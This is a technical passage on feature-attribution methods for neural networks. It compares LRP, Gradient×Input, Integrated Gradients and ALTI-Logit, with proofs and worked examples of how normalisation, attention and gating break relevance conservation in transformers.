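$$\text{Attn}^l_n = \sum_{j \le n} T^l_{nj} + b^l_O, \qquad T^l_{nj} = \sum_h a^{l,h}_{nj}\big(x_j^{l-1} L_j^l W_V^{l,h} W_O^{l,h} + \theta^{l,h}\big)$$

The index $h$ runs over the heads, $W_V$ is the matrix that produces the values, and $L_j^l$ is LayerNorm written as a matrix. The vector $\theta^{l,h}$ collects the biases of LayerNorm and of the values. Position $j$ changes the gap in layer $l$ by $\Delta^l_j = T^l_{nj} \cdot U_y$. Because $\theta^{l,h}$ is part of $T^l_{nj}$, ALTI-Logit credits these biases to the positions the head attends to, while LRP keeps them separate. ALTI-Logit keeps only the output bias $b_O^l$ separate.

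The change $\Delta^l_j$ belongs to a position and not yet to a token, since by layer 8 the vector at "the" may contain information from "report". To estimate this mixing, ALTI-Logit uses a method that Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, had developed for BERT-type models. They write the output $y_i$ of an attention block, including the residual connection, as a sum of vectors $T_{ij}$ from the positions $j$. A vector close to the output counts as a large contribution:

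$$c_{ij} = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \|y_i\|_1 - \|y_i - T_{ij}\|_1\big)}{\sum_k \max\big(0,\ \|y_i\|_1 - \|y_i - T_{ik}\|_1\big)}$$

Suppose the output (3, 1) is the sum of the vectors (2, 1) and (1, 0). The output has size 4, and the two vectors lie at distances of 1 and 3 from it. Subtracting each distance from 4 gives 3 and 1, and dividing these by their total gives contributions of 0.75 and 0.25. If the vectors had been (4, 1) and (−1, 0), which have the same sum, the second would get 0 because its distance from the output, 5, is greater than the output's size. The contributions are never negative, and they add up to 1 for each position.

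Ferrando and colleagues preferred distance over vector length, an earlier measure, for two reasons. Vectors inside these models tend to point in similar directions, so direction matters as well as length. A few unusually large entries can also dominate a Euclidean length.

Multiplying the matrices of all layers below $l$ gives $M^{l-1} = C^{l-1} \cdots C^1$, whose entry $m^{l-1}_{js}$ estimates how much of the vector at position $j$ comes from input token $s$. The score of the token is

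$$R_s = \sum_l \sum_j m^{l-1}_{js}\, \Delta^l_j$$

In an example from Ferrando and colleagues, two positions add 10 and 4 to the logit of "time". The token "upon" makes up half of the first position's vector and a quarter of the second's, so its score is 5 + 1 = 6.

This last step assumes that every part of a mixed vector affects the logit in proportion to its size. Suppose a quarter of the vector at "the" comes from "report", and an attention head uses only the information about whether a word is singular or plural, which came entirely from "report". ALTI-Logit would still give "report" a quarter of the head's effect and "the" most of the rest. LRP avoids this assumption because it follows individual numbers through the weights.

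The MLPs at the last position are missing from the token scores altogether. ALTI-Logit records how much each of them adds to the gap but does not trace that amount back to earlier tokens. The full sum is

$$y = \sum_s R_s + \sum_l \text{MLP}^l_n \cdot U_y + x_n^0 \cdot U_y + \text{bias terms}$$

The omission matters for subject-verb agreement. Ferrando and colleagues found an MLP neuron that promotes singular verbs when the subject is singular. If attention brings the grammatical number of "report" to the last position and such a neuron then promotes "has", the neuron's contribution counts toward its MLP and not toward "report". But the outputs of MLPs at earlier positions are part of the vectors $x_j^{l-1}$, so the token scores include whatever attention later takes from those vectors.

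Several other methods share parts of this procedure but decompose different quantities. GlobEnc also multiplies contribution matrices across layers, but it measures contributions by vector length and includes the LayerNorm that follows the MLP, as the 2022 paper by Ferrando and colleagues describes. It estimates how much of each token is in a final vector, without reference to a particular logit. DecompX keeps a separate vector for each input token at every position and carries these vectors through all the layers, including the MLPs, to the output score. According to Mehri and colleagues, the computation it requires grows with the number of tokens. *Not Just a Black Box* introduced DeepLIFT, which, like IG, divides the difference between the output for the actual input and the output for a reference input.

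### What a relevance score claims

A relevance of 2 for "report" means that 2 of the 3 units of the gap are assigned to "report" under a particular linearisation of the model. The linearisation is the set of choices that turn the model into a sum, such as holding attention weights constant or dividing a product equally. Arras and colleagues describe these choices as simplifying assumptions that explaining the logit itself requires and that gradient methods do not make. A different linearisation can give "report" a different share of the same 3 units.

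A token's score alone is not enough to predict what the model would do without that token. Suppose an attention head gives three tokens weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Each token's value would add 3 to the gap at full weight, so the head adds 3 in total. With the weights held constant, the first token's share is 0.67 × 3, or about 2, which is two thirds of the relevance. If that token were absent, the softmax would raise the other two weights to 0.73 and 0.27, and the head would still add 3.

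An input can also get a score of zero even if the output depends on it. In the earlier saturation example, $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$, the ReLU outputs 0, so LRP-0 assigns the whole output to the constant 1 and nothing to $x$, even though setting $x$ to 0 would make the output 0. The scores sum exactly to the output in both examples.

Relevance and removal agree when a model's output is a sum of contributions from each token. If attention weights, normalisation factors and the ratio of each activation to its input all stayed at their computed values, setting a token's embedding to zero would lower the target by exactly that token's LRP-0 relevance. A real transformer recomputes these quantities when a token is removed, so the actual change in the target can differ from the token's relevance by an amount that depends on the model and the sentence.

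## When the two kinds of score are equal

In the saturation example, LRP-0 and Gradient×Input both gave the input a score of zero. The two methods' scores for each input are equal in a network made of linear layers, ReLU units and max-pooling (a layer that outputs the largest of its inputs), as long as LRP counts the bias as part of each neuron's total. Proofs appear in *Not Just a Black Box* and in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors on the interpretation of neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2016).

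### An example by hand

A small network with two inputs and two hidden units shows the agreement:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(2x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad y = h_1 + 3h_2$$

At $x = (1, 2)$ the first unit outputs 4. The second receives −1 and outputs 0, so $y = 4$.

Because $h_2$ is switched off, a small change in either input affects $y$ only through $h_1$, so the gradient is (2, 1). Gradient×Input multiplies the gradient by the inputs, which gives the scores (2, 2).

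LRP-0 starts with a relevance of 4 at the output. All of it goes to $h_1$, since $h_2$ contributes nothing. Within $h_1$, the inputs contribute 2 · 1 = 2 and 1 · 2 = 2 to the total of 4, so the scores are again (2, 2). The gradient norm gives different scores, 2 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$, so it ranks $x_1$ first.

### The proof

Let $a_i$ be the outputs of one layer, or the inputs $x_i$ at the bottom of the network. Unit $j$ in the next layer computes $z_j = \sum_i a_i w_{ij} + b_j$ and outputs $a_j = g(z_j)$, where $g$ is the activation function.

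The idea is to write the relevance of every unit as its output times a multiplier, $R_j = a_j m_j$. This works at the top, where the relevance is $y$ and the multiplier is 1. If it works for the units $j$ of one layer, LRP-0 gives the layer below

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\, a_j m_j = a_i \sum_j w_{ij}\,\frac{g(z_j)}{z_j}\, m_j$$

This again has the form $R_i = a_i m_i$, so the multipliers follow a rule that we can compare with the chain rule:

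$$m_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,\frac{g(z_j)}{z_j}\, m_j, \qquad \frac{\partial y}{\partial a_i} = \sum_j w_{ij}\; g'(z_j)\, \frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}$$

Both start from 1 at the top and use the same weights. They differ only in the factor for the activation, which is the ratio $g(z)/z$ for LRP-0 and the slope $g'(z)$ for the gradient. For ReLU, the ratio and the slope are both 1 when $z$ is positive and both 0 when $z$ is negative. (At exactly zero neither exists, and software usually sets both to 0.) The multipliers are therefore the derivatives, and at the input

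$$R_i = x_i\, \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}$$

which is Gradient×Input. In a language model each $x_i$ would be one number of an embedding, and adding up the scores of a token's numbers preserves the equality.

Max-pooling keeps the two scores equal, because LRP assigns all the relevance to the largest input, and the derivative of the maximum is 1 for that input and 0 for the others.

A bias acts like an input with the constant value 1, so its relevance is $b_j$ times the derivative of $y$ with respect to $b_j$. In a ReLU network, these bias terms add up to the difference between $y$ and the sum of the Gradient×Input scores.

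Once the input determines which ReLU units are on, the whole network is equivalent to a single linear function. Kindermans and colleagues therefore describe the network as generating a new function for each data point. Both methods return the terms of that linear function, so their scores are equal.

### Other activation functions

The derivation used ReLU only in its last step, so the formula for the multipliers holds for other activations too. Ancona and colleagues state this general result: if ε is small enough to neglect, ε-LRP is Gradient×Input with $g(z)/z$ in place of $g'(z)$ at every activation. Written out over all routes from input $i$ to the target, it is

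$$R_i = x_i \sum_{\text{routes}} \Big(\prod w\Big)\Big(\prod \frac{g(z)}{z}\Big)$$

For each route, the formula takes one product over the weights and another over the activations. It covers fully connected, convolutional and recurrent layers, but not units that multiply two computed signals. It also makes LRP easy to program. Ancona and colleagues needed only a few lines of code to override the slope of each activation, and then ran ordinary backpropagation.

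With a curved activation, Gradient×Input and LRP-0 can rank inputs in opposite orders. Take $y = \tanh(2x_1) + \tanh(0.5x_2)$ at (1, 1). The first tanh is nearly flat at this point, so Gradient×Input gives about 0.14 to $x_1$ and 0.39 to $x_2$. LRP-0 gives each input the full output of its tanh, about 0.96 for $x_1$ and 0.46 for $x_2$, so it ranks $x_1$ first.

If $g(0) = 0$, as for ReLU and tanh, the ratio $g(z)/z$ is also the average slope of $g$ between 0 and $z$. LRP-0 then does at each unit what IG does for the whole network, and in the tanh example IG from a zero baseline gives the same 0.96 and 0.46. In deeper networks the two can differ, because the product of the average slopes along a route is not generally the average slope of the route. Ancona and colleagues proved that DeepLIFT with a zero baseline does equal LRP in any network that has no biases and whose activation functions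 satisfy $g(0) = 0$.

The sigmoid function, which outputs 0.5 at zero, has no such interpretation. At $z = 0.01$ its slope is 0.25, but its ratio of output to input is about 50. If two inputs contribute 3 and −2.99 to a sigmoid unit, LRP-0 divides the output of about 0.5 into shares of roughly 151 and −150.

Ancona and colleagues observed the practical effect in networks that recognise handwritten digits. LRP failed to produce meaningful scores for networks with sigmoid or softplus, a smooth function that, like sigmoid, is nonzero at zero. It concentrated relevance on a few pixels, and they suspected that the large ratios were the cause. The networks were still 98.6 and 98.8 per cent accurate, compared with 99.1 per cent for ReLU.

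### The conditions one by one

Each condition enters the proof at a particular step.

| Condition | Where the proof uses it |
|---|---|
| LRP starts from the target value $y$ | The multiplier at the top is 1, like the derivative of $y$ with respect to itself |
| Each unit receives a weighted sum with fixed weights, and LRP shares relevance in proportion to its terms | Both recursions multiply by the same $w_{ij}$ |
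| The denominator includes the bias | Only the full sum $z_j$ turns $a_j$ over the denominator into $g(z_j)/z_j$ |
| ε is zero | Any addition to $z_j$ changes the same ratio |
| The activation is a straight line through the origin on each side of zero | The ratio equals the slope |
| Max-pooling sends all relevance to the largest input | The shares match derivatives of 1 and 0 |

*Not Just a Black Box* states the condition more loosely, requiring only that activations be piecewise linear. This is too broad, because a ReLU capped at 1 is piecewise linear, but at $z = 2$ its ratio of output to input is 0.5 and its slope is 0.

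Residual additions satisfy the conditions because adding two signals is a linear layer with weights of 1. GELU, normalisation, attention weights and gates don't satisfy them.

The value from which LRP starts can reverse a ranking. Suppose a classifier has the logit $x_1 - 3x_2$, which is −2 at (1, 1), and a sigmoid turns this into a probability of 0.12. Gradient×Input for the logit gives (1, −3). If LRP starts from the probability and passes 0.12 to the logit unchanged, dividing by the negative logit flips both signs, and the scores become about (−0.06, 0.18). *Not Just a Black Box* avoids this by explaining the linear value before the final nonlinearity. The gap between the logits of "has" and "have" is already such a value.

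The max-pooling condition matters in the same way. For $y = \max(3x_1, 2x_2) + 2x_3$ with all inputs at 1, the scores are (3, 0, 2). A rule that split the maximum between its two candidates in proportion to their values would give (1.8, 1.2, 2) and rank $x_3$ first instead of $x_1$.

### Leaving out the bias

Some versions of LRP divide by the sum of the inputs' contributions alone. Consider

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(3x_1), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(2x_2 + 2), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2$$

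At (1, 1) the hidden units output 3 and 4, so $y = 7$. Gradient×Input gives (3, 2). LRP-0 with the bias in the denominator gives the same scores, because $x_2$ contributes 2 of the second unit's 4 and the bias contributes the other 2. Without the bias in the denominator, $x_2$ receives the whole 4, so the scores are (3, 4) and $x_2$ ranks above $x_1$.

The second pair of scores adds up to 7, but part of the score of $x_2$ comes from the bias, as it does when the bias share is spread over the inputs. Setting $x_2$ to zero would lower $y$ by only 2.

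Leaving out the bias can also change the sign of a score. For $y = \text{ReLU}(3 - x)$ at $x = 1$, the output is 2 and the input contributes −1. Gradient×Input and LRP-0 both give −1, which is the correct sign because raising $x$ lowers $y$. If the bias is left out, LRP-0 divides −1 by −1, multiplies the result by the output, and assigns the input +2. A comparison between LRP and Gradient×Input therefore needs to specify how the LRP software handles biases, even if both methods use the same model and target.

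### The stabiliser changes the ranking too

A positive ε alters the multiplier in a simple way. Bassi, Decherchi and Cavalli (2024), in *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks*, give the formula for ReLU networks, which they take from the study that introduced the original ISNet, an image classifier. An active unit no longer passes on its multiplier at full strength but multiplies it by

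$$\frac{z}{z + \varepsilon}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a unit at $z = 4$ passes on 99.8 per cent of what it receives, and a unit at $z = 0.01$ passes on half. Inactive units still pass on nothing. With $\varepsilon = 0$, the factor is 1 for every active unit, and the calculation gives the ordinary gradient again.

The loss depends on a unit's own size, not on how much it matters to the output. Take

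$$y = 10\cdot\text{ReLU}(0.5x_1) + \text{ReLU}(4x_2)$$

at (1, 1), where the hidden units output 0.5 and 4. The first contributes more to $y$ because of its large outgoing weight, and both methods give the scores (5, 4). If LRP applies $\varepsilon = 0.5$ at the hidden units, the first score is halved to 2.5, while the second falls only to about 3.6. In this network the order reverses once ε exceeds about 0.15.

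The function $10\cdot\text{ReLU}(0.5x_1)$ is the same as $\text{ReLU}(5x_1)$. If we write the network the second way, its first hidden unit outputs 5, and the same ε gives scores of about 4.5 and 3.6, with $x_1$ again first. The ε-rule thus violates implementation invariance, the requirement that two networks computing the same function receive the same attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues made this one of their axioms, and IG satisfies it because IG depends only on the function's gradients.

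Researchers disagree about whether the damping is desirable. Arras and colleagues point out that the value of ε is fairly arbitrary and that an explicit stabiliser may add noise or weaken the scores, especially where the denominator is small. They prefer to compute LRP-0 through Gradient×Input, which involves no division and so needs no stabiliser. Bassi and colleagues regard the damping as a useful filter, because LRP-0 scores are noisy in deep networks.

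Their evidence comes from training image classifiers to ignore backgrounds by penalising relevance outside the object. One test used photographs of 120 dog breeds, each with a number in the background that revealed the breed. Three LRP-based versions scored between 0.80 and 0.91 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, and they did equally well without the number. A version that penalised Gradient×Input scored 0.55. The gap was small on handwritten digits, where the images were small and the network shallower. There, the Gradient×Input version reached about 95 per cent accuracy and the LRP-based versions reached 97 to 98.

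These results suggest that ε makes scores easier to optimise in deep networks, but they do not establish that the damped scores describe a trained network better. Small activations may be mostly noise in the networks that Bassi and colleagues trained, but in the example above the smaller activation contributed more to the output.

### Integrated Gradients joins the equality

If a ReLU network has no biases at all, IG from a zero baseline also gives the same scores. Shrinking the whole input by a factor $\alpha$ shrinks every $z_j$ by the same factor, so no sum changes sign and the same units stay on. The gradient is therefore constant along the path from zero to the input, and the average in the IG formula is the gradient at the input:

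$$\text{IG}_i = x_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}(\alpha x)\, d\alpha = x_i\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}(x)$$

In the first example of this section, the hidden sums are $4\alpha$ and $-\alpha$. The second unit stays off along the whole path, and IG gives (2, 2) like the other methods. Max-pooling layers preserve the result because the largest input remains the largest.

Biases can make IG differ from Gradient×Input even when LRP-0 and Gradient×Input agree. For $y = 1.5x_1 + \text{ReLU}(2x_2 - 1)$ at (1, 1), LRP-0 and Gradient×Input both give (1.5, 2), and LRP-0 assigns the remaining −1 to the bias. IG gives (1.5, 1) because the unit is off for the first half of the path. The ranking flips although every condition in the table holds. The same thing happened in the saturation example. A bias that never switches a unit on or off along the path doesn't cause this difference. In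 the earlier network with $\text{ReLU}(2x_2 + 2)$, for example, IG agrees with Gradient×Input at (3, 2).

The argument relies on positive homogeneity. A function is positively homogeneous of order $k$ if $f(\alpha x) = \alpha^k f(x)$ for every positive $\alpha$. A bias-free ReLU network has order 1. Ancona and colleagues showed the equality for linear models, and *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) extends it to positively homogeneous functions of any order $k \ge 1$.

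For orders above 1, the scores agree up to a constant factor. Differentiating the definition shows that the gradient at $\alpha x$ is $\alpha^{k-1}$ times the gradient at $x$. The average of $\alpha^{k-1}$ between 0 and 1 is $1/k$, so

$$\text{IG}_i = \frac{1}{k}\, x_i\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}$$

The product of an attention weight and a value, taken by itself, has order $k = 2$, which is why Gradient×Input gave each factor a score of 2 and IG gave each a score of 1. Multiplying every input's score by the same $1/k$ doesn't change how the inputs rank.

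In networks with this property, one forward and one backward pass give the exact IG scores without approximating an integral. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* calls Gradient×Input 𝒳-Gradient when it is applied to these networks. The formula is the same, but in these networks it provably satisfies axioms that Gradient×Input generally violates.

### Equal scores can still mispredict removal

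In a bias-free ReLU network, the three methods perform the same calculation, so their exact agreement is not independent confirmation. In the two-unit example, all three give $x_2$ a score of +2. Yet setting $x_2$ to zero raises $y$ from 4 to 5, because it switches on $h_2$, which has an outgoing weight of 3. The scores describe the network with its current pattern of active units, and removing an input can change that pattern.

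Removal gives the same scores as the other methods only when the model behaves linearly. Ancona and colleagues found a nearly linear case in language when they trained a shallow ReLU network to classify the sentiment of film reviews. All five of their methods, including removing one word at a time, gave practically the same scores, so each word apparently contributed to the classification regardless of its context. A gated recurrent network reached the same accuracy on this task, 87.3 per cent, but DeepLIFT and IG disagreed on it.

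Kindermans and colleagues mention another limit, which is that dividing the output this way assumes the data contain no structured noise. Suppose $x_1$ is a signal plus interference, $x_2$ is the interference alone, and the network computes $y = x_1 - x_2$ to recover the signal. With a signal of 1 and interference of 4, the scores are (5, −4). They correctly describe the network's arithmetic, but $x_2$ carries no signal and still gets a large score.

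### The choice of rule

Within this class of networks, a disagreement between LRP and Gradient×Input must come from the LRP rule, including its treatment of biases and ε. Consider

$$y = \text{ReLU}(4x_1 - 3x_2) + \text{ReLU}(2x_2)$$

at (1, 1), where the two units output 1 and 2. LRP-0, Gradient×Input and IG from zero all give (4, −1). The rule that passes relevance only through positive contributions gives the first unit's 1 to $x_1$ and the second unit's 2 to $x_2$, so the scores are (1, 2). Both pairs add up to 3, and nothing about the network has changed between them.

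Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*. They used a trained ReLU network with three hidden layers to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that are a standard example of chaos in weather research, and computed scores for every pair of input and output at 500 points.

Higgs and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between Gradient×Input and ε-LRP at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, which they call relatively large. The correlation was also 0.95 with a rule that gives extra emphasis to positive weights but keeps the negative contributions. It fell to 0.68 with the positive-only rule, and to 0.50 when they ignored the signs of the scores. They had applied the positive-only rule in only the second-to-last layer and the ε-rule everywhere else.

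## Why transformer layers make them differ

Normalisation, attention, multiplicative gates and curved activations such as GELU break the conditions under which LRP-0 and Gradient×Input are equal. GPT-2 has three of these operations in every layer, and Llama models have all four. Each operation changes the total of the Gradient×Input scores differently, whereas decomposition methods use rules that keep the total constant.

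### Gradient×Input as a relevance rule

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, the paper that introduced CP-LRP, located the differences by writing Gradient×Input in the form of an LRP rule. Suppose a layer turns the inputs $x_i$ into the outputs $z_j$. Let $R(x_i) = x_i\,\partial y/\partial x_i$ and $R(z_j) = z_j\,\partial y/\partial z_j$ be the Gradient×Input scores on the two sides. The chain rule then gives

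$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{x_i}{z_j}\,R(z_j)$$

In a linear layer the derivative is the weight $w_{ij}$, and the formula is LRP-0. For any other layer, it shows how much relevance Gradient×Input passes to each input, so we can check whether the layer conserves the total. Adding up over the inputs gives

$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{\partial y}{\partial z_j}\Big(\sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x_i}\Big)$$

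The expression in brackets is the rate at which $z_j$ changes when all the inputs grow by the same factor. If increasing every input by one per cent also increases $z_j$ by one per cent, the expression equals $z_j$ and the layer conserves relevance. This property is called positive homogeneity of order 1, and a layer of order $k$ multiplies the total relevance by $k$. Normalisation has order 0 and a product of two signals has order 2. Attention and GELU have no fixed order, so their effect on the total depends on the input.

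### Normalisation cancels the total

For LayerNorm without its gain and bias, Proposition 3.2 of Ali and colleagues reads

$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \Big(1 - \frac{\text{Var}[x]}{\varepsilon + \text{Var}[x]}\Big)\sum_j R(z_j)$$

Here ε is the small constant that LayerNorm adds under the square root to avoid dividing by zero, not the stabiliser of the ε-rule. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$ and a variance of 1, the inputs receive about a hundred-thousandth of the outputs' relevance. Ali and colleagues call this a relevance collapse. Subtracting the mean is linear and conserves relevance, so the division causes the whole loss.

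The output of normalisation does not depend on the length of its input, so its rate of change under scaling is zero, and so is the sum of the scores. The constant $\varepsilon$ makes this slightly inexact. *Power law graph attention* (2026) proves that LayerNorm is exactly scale-invariant only at $\varepsilon = 0$. Adding the same number to every entry leaves the output unchanged even when $\varepsilon$ is not zero.

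For RMSNorm without a gain, applied to (3, 4), the root mean square is 3.54. If the target is the first output, its value is 3/3.54 = 0.849.

| | Entry 3 | Entry 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | 0.543 | −0.543 | 0 |
| Divisor held constant | 0.849 | 0 | 0.849 |

Mehri and colleagues explain the zero with a general result about quotients. If the numerator and the divisor each conserve relevance, the numerator receives a share equal to the output and the divisor receives the negative of that amount. In the example, these shares are 0.849 and −0.849. The divisor's share is split between the entries in proportion to their squares, 9 and 16, which gives −0.306 and −0.543. The entry 3 also receives the numerator's 0.849, so its score is 0.543.

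The entry 4 has a negative score because raising it increases the divisor, which lowers the target. For example, raising it to 4.4 lowers the target from 0.849 to 0.797. A decomposition that holds the divisor constant omits this effect and gives the entry a score of 0.

Neither row of the table matches the effects of both removals. Setting the entry 4 to zero raises the target by 0.566, close to the 0.543 that Gradient×Input implies. Setting the entry 3 to zero lowers the target by 0.849, as the decomposition implies, while Gradient×Input implies a drop of only 0.543.

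A model's components compete in the same way. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) describes a zero-sum dynamic in which a larger output from one component shrinks the normalised contributions of all the others. Removing a component lowers the divisor, so the remaining contributions grow, an effect that Rushing and Nanda had identified as a form of self-repair. The 2025 paper treats the gradient's sensitivity to this compensation as an error, because it makes the removed component look less important. Excluding the compensation is appropriate for measuring what a component adds directly, but less so for predicting the model's output without that component, because the compensation does occur when the component is removed.

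### The final residual stream

The last normalisation before the logits has a consequence for every component score. Let $x$ be the residual stream at the last position after all the layers, and let $c$ be one of its parts, such as the output of an attention block. With RMSNorm, and with its gain folded into $U_y$ as before, the Gradient×Input score of $c$ is

$$c \cdot \frac{\partial y}{\partial x} = \frac{c \cdot U_y}{\text{RMS}(x)} - y\,\frac{c \cdot x}{\|x\|^2}$$

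The first term is the part's direct contribution to the gap between "has" and "have", and these contributions add up to the gap. The subtracted term is a share of the gap proportional to how much $c$ adds to the squared length of the stream. These shares also add up to the gap, so the scores add up to zero. LayerNorm gives the same result after subtracting the means, except that its bias contributes a separate share of the gap.

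Suppose the gap is 3. One block contributes 1 directly and accounts for half of the stream's squared length, so its Gradient×Input score is 1 − (0.5 × 3) = −0.5. Another contributes 0.8 and accounts for a tenth of the squared length, so its score is 0.8 − (0.1 × 3) = 0.5. The first block ranks higher by direct contribution, but Gradient×Input ranks it lower and gives it a negative score. That score is correct as a rate, because making the first block's output slightly larger would reduce the other contributions by more than it increased the block's own, which would narrow the gap.

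### Which representation has a zero sum

The zero sum for the final stream doesn't extend to the token embeddings. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) notes that LayerNorm's scale invariance extends to a whole classifier only if there are no additive steps, such as residual connections and biases. In its experiments on a three-dimensional topology task, a stack of normalised attention layers without residual connections easily became scale-invariant, and the input projection's bias was the only source of error. In a full transformer, the residual stream was another source of error.

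GPT-2 and Llama models normalise the input to each block. If every embedding grows by one per cent, the first attention block still receives the same normalised vectors and adds the same output. That output is now smaller relative to the embeddings, which changes the direction of the residual stream and can change the logits.

A related sum is zero, however. Suppose we enlarge the embedding of "report" by one per cent, and also everything that the blocks add to the stream at that position. The stream there is then one per cent longer at every depth but points in the same direction, so every block reads the same normalised vector as before and $y$ doesn't change. Ignoring ε, it follows that

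$$x_i \cdot \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i} = -\sum_b b_i \cdot \frac{\partial y}{\partial b_i}$$

where $b_i$ runs over the outputs of all the attention and MLP blocks at position $i$. The Gradient×Input score of an embedding is minus the combined score of what the model later writes at the same position. It measures whether $y$ would grow if the embedding made up more of the stream there and the block outputs less.

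This is a legitimate question, but it differs greatly from asking how much "report" contributes. In a Llama-type model with a single layer, the last position receives information from "report" through attention, and nothing uses the block outputs at the position of "report". The right-hand side is therefore zero, so "report" gets a Gradient×Input score of zero even if the gap depends on it entirely. The same holds for every token except the last. Holding the divisors and attention weights constant gives each of these tokens the share that its value adds. The gradient norm can also be large for "report", since only changes along the embedding's own direction have no effect.

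In a deeper model, later layers take as input the combined embedding and block outputs at each position, so the scores are generally not zero. In GPT-2, $x_i$ is the sum of a word vector and a position vector, and the formula applies to that sum. A score for the word vector alone also depends on how that vector combines with the position vector.

For each token, BERT adds a word vector, a position vector and a vector for the text segment, then applies a LayerNorm to the sum before the first block. Gradient×Input on the summed vectors before this LayerNorm gives every token a score of zero, apart from the effect of ε, so it can't rank the tokens. After the LayerNorm, the individual scores and their total can be nonzero. The word vector alone can also have a nonzero score, but the scores of the position and segment vectors then cancel it. A published Gradient×Input ranking for BERT is therefore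 hard to interpret unless the reader knows which of these vectors the scores refer to.

### Integrated Gradients and normalisation

Integrated Gradients should solve the problem, because its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline for any such function. Mehri and colleagues prove that the usual approximation loses this property for LayerNorm. With a zero baseline and a fixed number of steps, the sum of the approximated scores also goes to zero as ε goes to zero.

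In the RMSNorm example with $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, the target rises from 0 to almost 0.849 within the first fraction of a per cent of the straight line from (0, 0) to (3, 4), then barely changes. With 50 evenly spaced points, the first lies at two per cent of the path, beyond the rise, so the approximated scores add up to about 0.0002.

This result applies to a LayerNorm alone. In a full model, the residual connections add other sources of change along the path, so the total doesn't necessarily vanish, but it can still be far from correct. A different baseline avoids the sudden rise at zero.

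### Attention adds a covariance

An attention head takes a weighted average of token vectors, and the weights depend on those same vectors. Let $s_{ij}$ be the matching score between the query at position $i$ and the key at position $j$, and let $o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} x_j$ be the output. (The value matrix comes afterwards as a separate linear layer.) Proposition 3.1 of Ali and colleagues writes $x_j$ for the vectors that supply keys and values and $x'_i$ for those that supply queries:

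$$\sum_j R(x_j) + \sum_i R(x'_i) = \sum_i R(o_i) + 2\sum_i \text{Cov}_i(s_i, x)\cdot\frac{\partial y}{\partial o_i}$$

The covariance treats the attention weights as probabilities:

$$\text{Cov}_i(s_i, x) = \sum_j a_{ij}\,(s_{ij} - \bar s_i)(x_j - \bar x_i)$$

The bars mark averages weighted by $a_{ij}$. Conservation fails unless the last term of the proposition is zero.

The proposition assumes that both averages, $\bar s_i$ and $\bar x_i$, are zero, but the equation above also holds for heads where they are not. This matters because $\bar x_i$ is the head's output, and a head with zero output would be of no interest. Ali and colleagues say that the assumption serves mainly to give a simple equation, and their appendix also derives the general case, in which the two extra terms are covariances even without centring. The equation does require matching scores that are pure products of queries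 and keys. If the model adds biases to the queries and keys, as GPT-2 does, some of the attribution goes to the biases.

The covariance appears twice because the matching scores depend on both the keys and the query. Making either one per cent larger scales every score by one per cent, which moves weight toward the tokens with the highest scores. If those tokens also have large values for the target, the output grows by more than the change in the values alone would produce.

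In a small example, the tokens are the numbers 2 and 0, which serve as both keys and values, and the query is 1. The matching scores are 2 and 0, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12, and the output is 0.88 · 2 = 1.76.

| | Token 2 | Token 0 | Query | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | 2.18 | 0 | 0.42 | 2.60 |
| Weights held constant | 1.76 | 0 | 0 | 1.76 |

The covariance of score and value is 0.42. Token 2 receives 0.42 through its key, in addition to the 1.76 for its value, and the query receives another 0.42. The attributions therefore exceed the output by 0.84, twice the covariance.

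With a query of −1, the weights swap, the output falls to 0.24, and the covariance becomes −0.42. The Gradient×Input scores then add up to −0.60, whereas treating the weights as constants gives a total of 0.24, equal to the output. A head can therefore receive a negative total for a positive output. This is an extreme case of what Ali and colleagues describe as over- or underrepresented heads. If one token has nearly all the weight, or if all matching scores are equal, the covariance is close to zero and the head nearly conserves relevance.

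Holding the weights constant removes the competition between tokens. Return to the query of 1 and raise the token 0 to 0.1. It now has a slightly higher matching score and takes weight from token 2, so the output drops from 1.762 to 1.753. The gradient has the correct negative sign here. With constant weights, the same change would appear to raise the output by 0.012. (Gradient×Input still gives the token a score of zero, because it multiplies the gradient by the token's value of 0.)

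In the Impressionists sentence, the query at the last position and the key of "report" help determine how much attention "report" gets. CP-LRP and ALTI-Logit give neither any credit for this and count only the value that "report" adds to the output. If the model finds the subject mainly by matching a query to a key, the gradient contains information about this step that these two decompositions leave out.

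### Gates count a product twice

Gradient×Input counted the earlier product of an attention weight and a value twice because, by the product rule, each factor receives the full output as its score. Mehri and colleagues prove that this happens for the product of any two functions that each conserve relevance when their bias shares are included.

The doubling reflects how the product responds to changes in its input. Both factors in a gated MLP depend on the same vector, so making that vector one per cent larger raises both factors and increases their product by about two per cent. Dividing the output between the factors keeps the total equal to the output, but the total no longer reflects this rate of change. *MambaLRP* (2024), an LRP method for Mamba models, which use a recurrent state instead of attention, gives half of the relevance to each factor of a gate.

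SwiGLU differs slightly from a plain product because it applies SiLU, a nonlinear function, to one of the factors. If the gate's input is 1 and the other factor is 2, SiLU turns the 1 into 0.731, and the output is 1.46. Gradient×Input assigns 1.46 to the other factor and 1.86 to the gate, a total of 3.32, or 2.27 times the output. The half-and-half rule assigns 0.73 to each.

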